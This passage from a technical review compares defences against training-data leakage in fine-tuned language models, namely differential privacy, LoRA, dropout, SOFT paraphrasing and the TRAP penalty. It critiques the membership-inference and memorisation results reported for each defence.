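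They conclude that private data leaks more when it resembles the pretraining data, that LoRA protects most consistently, and that developers need privacy budgets below $\varepsilon=0.1$. The evidence for the first conclusion is thin. At $\varepsilon=8$, the average AUC was 0.78 on similar data and 0.73 on different data, but the chat dialogues in the different data also averaged 0.78, so the whole gap comes from German Wikipedia. Book passages from Pythia's pretraining data also leaked about as much as passages from the same source that were not in it.

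The results at $\varepsilon=0.1$ have a more serious problem, because full fine-tuning averaged 0.75 on similar data and reached 0.80 on code, far above the limit of 0.548. Something other than a single chunk's influence on the target model is probably helping the attack. For instance, the reference model may have been trained on some of the non-members, which would make their low loss under that model easy to recognise. The members and non-members may also have differed in some other way, or the privacy calculation may contain an error.

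When Marek and colleagues calibrated the loss with the public base model instead, the AUCs at $\varepsilon=0.1$ were all between 0.50 and 0.52, which is within the limit set by the guarantee. At $\varepsilon=8$, they were 0.50 to 0.52 on different data and 0.51 to 0.66 on similar data. Without privacy, the averages were 0.88 and 0.97 respectively, so even the loose budget removed most of what this attacker could detect. The case for budgets below 0.1 depends on the attack with the trained reference model, and someone needs to explain that attack's excess AUC before developers adopt such budgets.

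LoRA's advantage also appears when both methods perform equally well. On code at $\varepsilon=8$, with perplexity at 4.8 for both methods, the AUC was 0.60 for LoRA and 0.83 for full fine-tuning. On German Wikipedia, the figures were 0.77 and 0.82 at similar perplexities. But in the main comparison, LoRA's AUC on German Wikipedia was only 0.59 at the same privacy budget, so changing the training settings made more difference on that dataset than the choice of method.

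The researchers also planted canaries by putting ten chosen tokens in front of 1% of the chunks, then measured exposure by ranking each of these openings against 256 unused ones. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the average exposure was about 1.44, the same as the average for an opening the model has never seen. Prefix tuning was the most exposed method in this test. LoRA and last-layer training resisted the attack even without differential privacy, although last-layer training had the highest membership AUC on different data at $\varepsilon=8$.

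None of these defenses protects the pretraining data. Given the openings of 505 Pile passages that a larger Pythia model is known to have memorized, most of the adapted models still reproduced more than 460 of the passages.

### Dropout, weight decay and excluded layers

Many developers would prefer a defence that costs less than DP-SGD. Ran and colleagues tried some standard remedies for overfitting on Llama-2 7B, always with LoRA. Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to rely on any particular combination of them. These are the AUC of the best attack and the validation loss:

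| Defence | News classification | Chatbot conversations | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 / 1.099 | 0.724 / 1.043 | 0.779 / 0.952 |
| Dropout, 95% | 0.610 / 1.098 | 0.611 / 1.043 | 0.691 / 0.959 |
| Dropout, 99% | 0.553 / 1.108 | 0.543 / 1.050 | 0.602 / 0.970 |
| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon=10$ | 0.539 / 1.223 | 0.525 / 1.080 | 0.527 / 1.090 |

On the news data, 95% dropout lowered the AUC by 0.154 with no increase in loss. This is close to a comparison at equal performance, so weaker learning is unlikely to explain the drop. The protection was weaker on the medical questions, where even 99% dropout left an AUC of 0.602.

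Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, had no useful effect, changing the best AUC by no more than 0.003 at any of four strengths. Leaving the up-projection and gate layers out of LoRA training lowered the AUC by 0.093 to 0.145. It reduced performance moderately on the medical questions and very little on the other two datasets.

Ran and colleagues tried many attacks but reported only AUCs for these defences, so a few people could still be easy to identify. Their attacks also scored whole texts, and such scores can miss a memorized phone number.

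### SOFT: rewriting the records that the model predicts well

The defence proposed in *SOFT* changes the training data instead of the training method:

1. Train on all the original records once.
2. Before each later epoch, measure the model's loss on every training record and its average loss on validation records.
3. Have another language model, such as GPT-4, paraphrase the training records whose loss is below that average. By default, it keeps the first half of each text and rewrites the second.
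4. Train on the paraphrases together with the remaining originals.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 1,000 texts from each of six sources and ran ten attacks. On average, SOFT lowered the AUC from 0.819 to 0.540 and the share of members found at a 1% FPR from 36.0% to 2.9%. LoRA without SOFT averaged 0.641 and 18.1%. One of the ten attacks uses only the words in a text, without querying the model, and including it moves all these averages closer to chance.

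SOFT led to modestly higher perplexity than ordinary fine-tuning. On scientific papers, perplexity was 12.26 before fine-tuning, 9.78 after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.49 with SOFT. The researchers describe the difference as a 7% increase, but it amounts to 29% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning.

They also tested attackers who know about the defence, using an attack that combines several scores:

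| Model and attacker | AUC | Members found at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.807 | 25.8% |
| SOFT, ordinary attacker | 0.568 | 3.3% |
| SOFT, attacker paraphrases the texts | 0.575 | 13.6% |
| SOFT, attacker copies the selection and paraphrasing | 0.595 | 14.9% |
| SOFT, attacker targets only unparaphrased text | 0.651 | 8.6% |

The AUCs partly support the paper's conclusion that these attackers leave SOFT's performance unaffected, but the detection rates do not. An attacker who copies the defence finds 4.5 times as many members as an ordinary attacker, and more than half as many as are found with no defence. A stronger attacker may do better. Comparing losses with a reference model found 89.2% of members on the same texts when the model was undefended, but nobody adapted that attack to SOFT. The attack also used OpenLLaMA 7B as its reference model, whereas a real attacker could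 download the target's own base model.

SOFT has two further weaknesses for private records. It selects texts with a low loss for paraphrasing, so an unusual patient's note may keep its original wording because the model predicts it badly. A faithful paraphrase can also preserve the patient's diagnosis or phone number, and the trial tested only membership inference. Paraphrasing with GPT-4 would also require sending the records to another company, although an open paraphrasing model gave similar protection with slightly worse performance.

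### TRAP: a penalty on memorized tokens

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues turn their comparison between two halves of the data into a defence. They freeze the model trained on one half and use it as the reference while they train the target model on the other. For each token $x_t$, the target's advantage is

$$a_t=\log p_{\text{target}}(x_t)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t)$$

Their defence, TRAP, adds a penalty wherever this advantage passes a threshold $\tau$, normally zero. Over $N$ tokens, the training loss is

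$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_t\left[-\log p_{\text{target}}(x_t)+w\max(0,\,a_t-\tau)\right]$$

If the next digit of a phone number has a probability of 0.3 under the target and 0.1 under the reference, the advantage is 1.10 and the penalty applies, without anyone having to mark which words are sensitive. The penalty multiplies the usual gradient by $1-w$. With $w=0.5$, the gradient that raises the digit's probability is halved, with $w=1$ it is zero, and with $w=2$ it is reversed, so training lowers the probability. If both models give the next word of a stock phrase a probability of 0.95, the advantage is zero and there is no penalty.

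If the target's log-probability advantage over the reference is at most the threshold $\tau$ for every token in a secret of $n$ tokens, the secret is at most $e^{n\tau}$ times as probable under the target as under the reference. For ten tokens and a threshold of 0.1, that is a factor of 2.7. The penalty discourages larger advantages but doesn't prevent them, so the finished model may exceed this bound.

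One trial compared TRAP with differential privacy, LoRA and about a dozen regularizers, including dropout, weight decay and Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training loss. The researchers tried a range of strengths for each method and stopped every run at its best-validation checkpoint. They then plotted the loss on unseen records against the worst of four memorization scores.

Almost all the regularizers stayed close to the undefended model on both measures. Differential privacy reduced memorization to the level of an untrained model only when it lost most of the benefit of fine-tuning. TRAP removed most of the measured memorization at nearly the same loss as ordinary training. On the student essays, LoRA was competitive, and TRAP combined with LoRA did best. On the job applications with 20 hidden favorite numbers, TRAP brought memorization close to that of an untrained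 model and raised the loss by only a few thousandths.

Dropout's poor performance in this trial does not necessarily contradict the LoRA-Leak result. Ran and colleagues used very high dropout rates in small adapters and scored whole texts, while this trial mostly updated all the weights and scored only the sensitive details.

The evidence for TRAP has several limits. The released model learns directly from only half the records, although it still beat models trained on all the records with other defences. The penalty can also miss details that appear in both halves, as the comparison itself does. Some tests had only 20 secrets, too few to rank defences that all score near chance. The researchers did not test an attacker who trains reference models to get around the penalty. However, TRAP's advantage held under each of the four scores, including the three it does not train against.

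### Does differential privacy cost too much?

Ran and colleagues call differential privacy impractical. At $\varepsilon=10$, it raised the validation loss by 0.04 to 0.14 and made training 7 to 31 times slower. But they kept the settings they had chosen for ordinary LoRA, including three epochs, even though the added noise made the loss fall more slowly. Noor and colleagues had better results when they tuned the settings separately for private training.

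In the SOFT trial, Llama 3.2 1B had a perplexity of 13.19 on scientific papers before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with differential privacy at $\varepsilon=10$ lowered it to 12.65, and fine-tuning with SOFT lowered it to 11.58 with similar AUCs. The comparison gave SOFT an advantage because it could update every weight, while the differentially private models trained only LoRA adapters.

The trials with the worst results for differential privacy also used small datasets, from 1,000 records for SOFT to a few thousand for TRAP and 10,000 for LoRA-Leak. Dataset size matters because it limits how far a developer can reduce noise by using larger batches. In DP-SGD, the noise in the average gradient has size $\sigma C/B$, so a batch of 1,024 records has 1/64 as much noise as a batch of 16 at the same $\sigma$. A developer with 100,000 records can use batches of 1,024 while including each record in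 few steps. If the dataset has only 1,000 records, every step would include nearly all of them, and the same privacy budget would require a much larger $\sigma$.

Private training has reduced performance less on larger datasets, at least on some measures. On 26,306 hospital discharge summaries, Szep and colleagues' private model lost only 0.018 of the 0.196 points that fine-tuning had added to the task score. On more than 118,000 facts from court cases, however, Lukas and colleagues found that perplexity rose from 9 to 14. Perplexity rises when a model fails to predict names and unusual details, and a private model should fail to predict many of them. A task score is therefore a fairer measure when the product doesn't need those details, provided that the score also covers rare cases. Marek and colleagues' results can't settle the question, because they matched losses between fine-tuning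 methods but not between private and ordinary training.

Differential privacy also limits how well any attack can succeed, including attacks nobody has tried. Under Che and colleagues' rule, the chance of extracting a random seven-digit phone number with one guess stays below 1% even at $\varepsilon=10$, provided that the number appears in only one record. Dropout, SOFT and TRAP offer no such guarantee, however well they did against the attacks in these trials.
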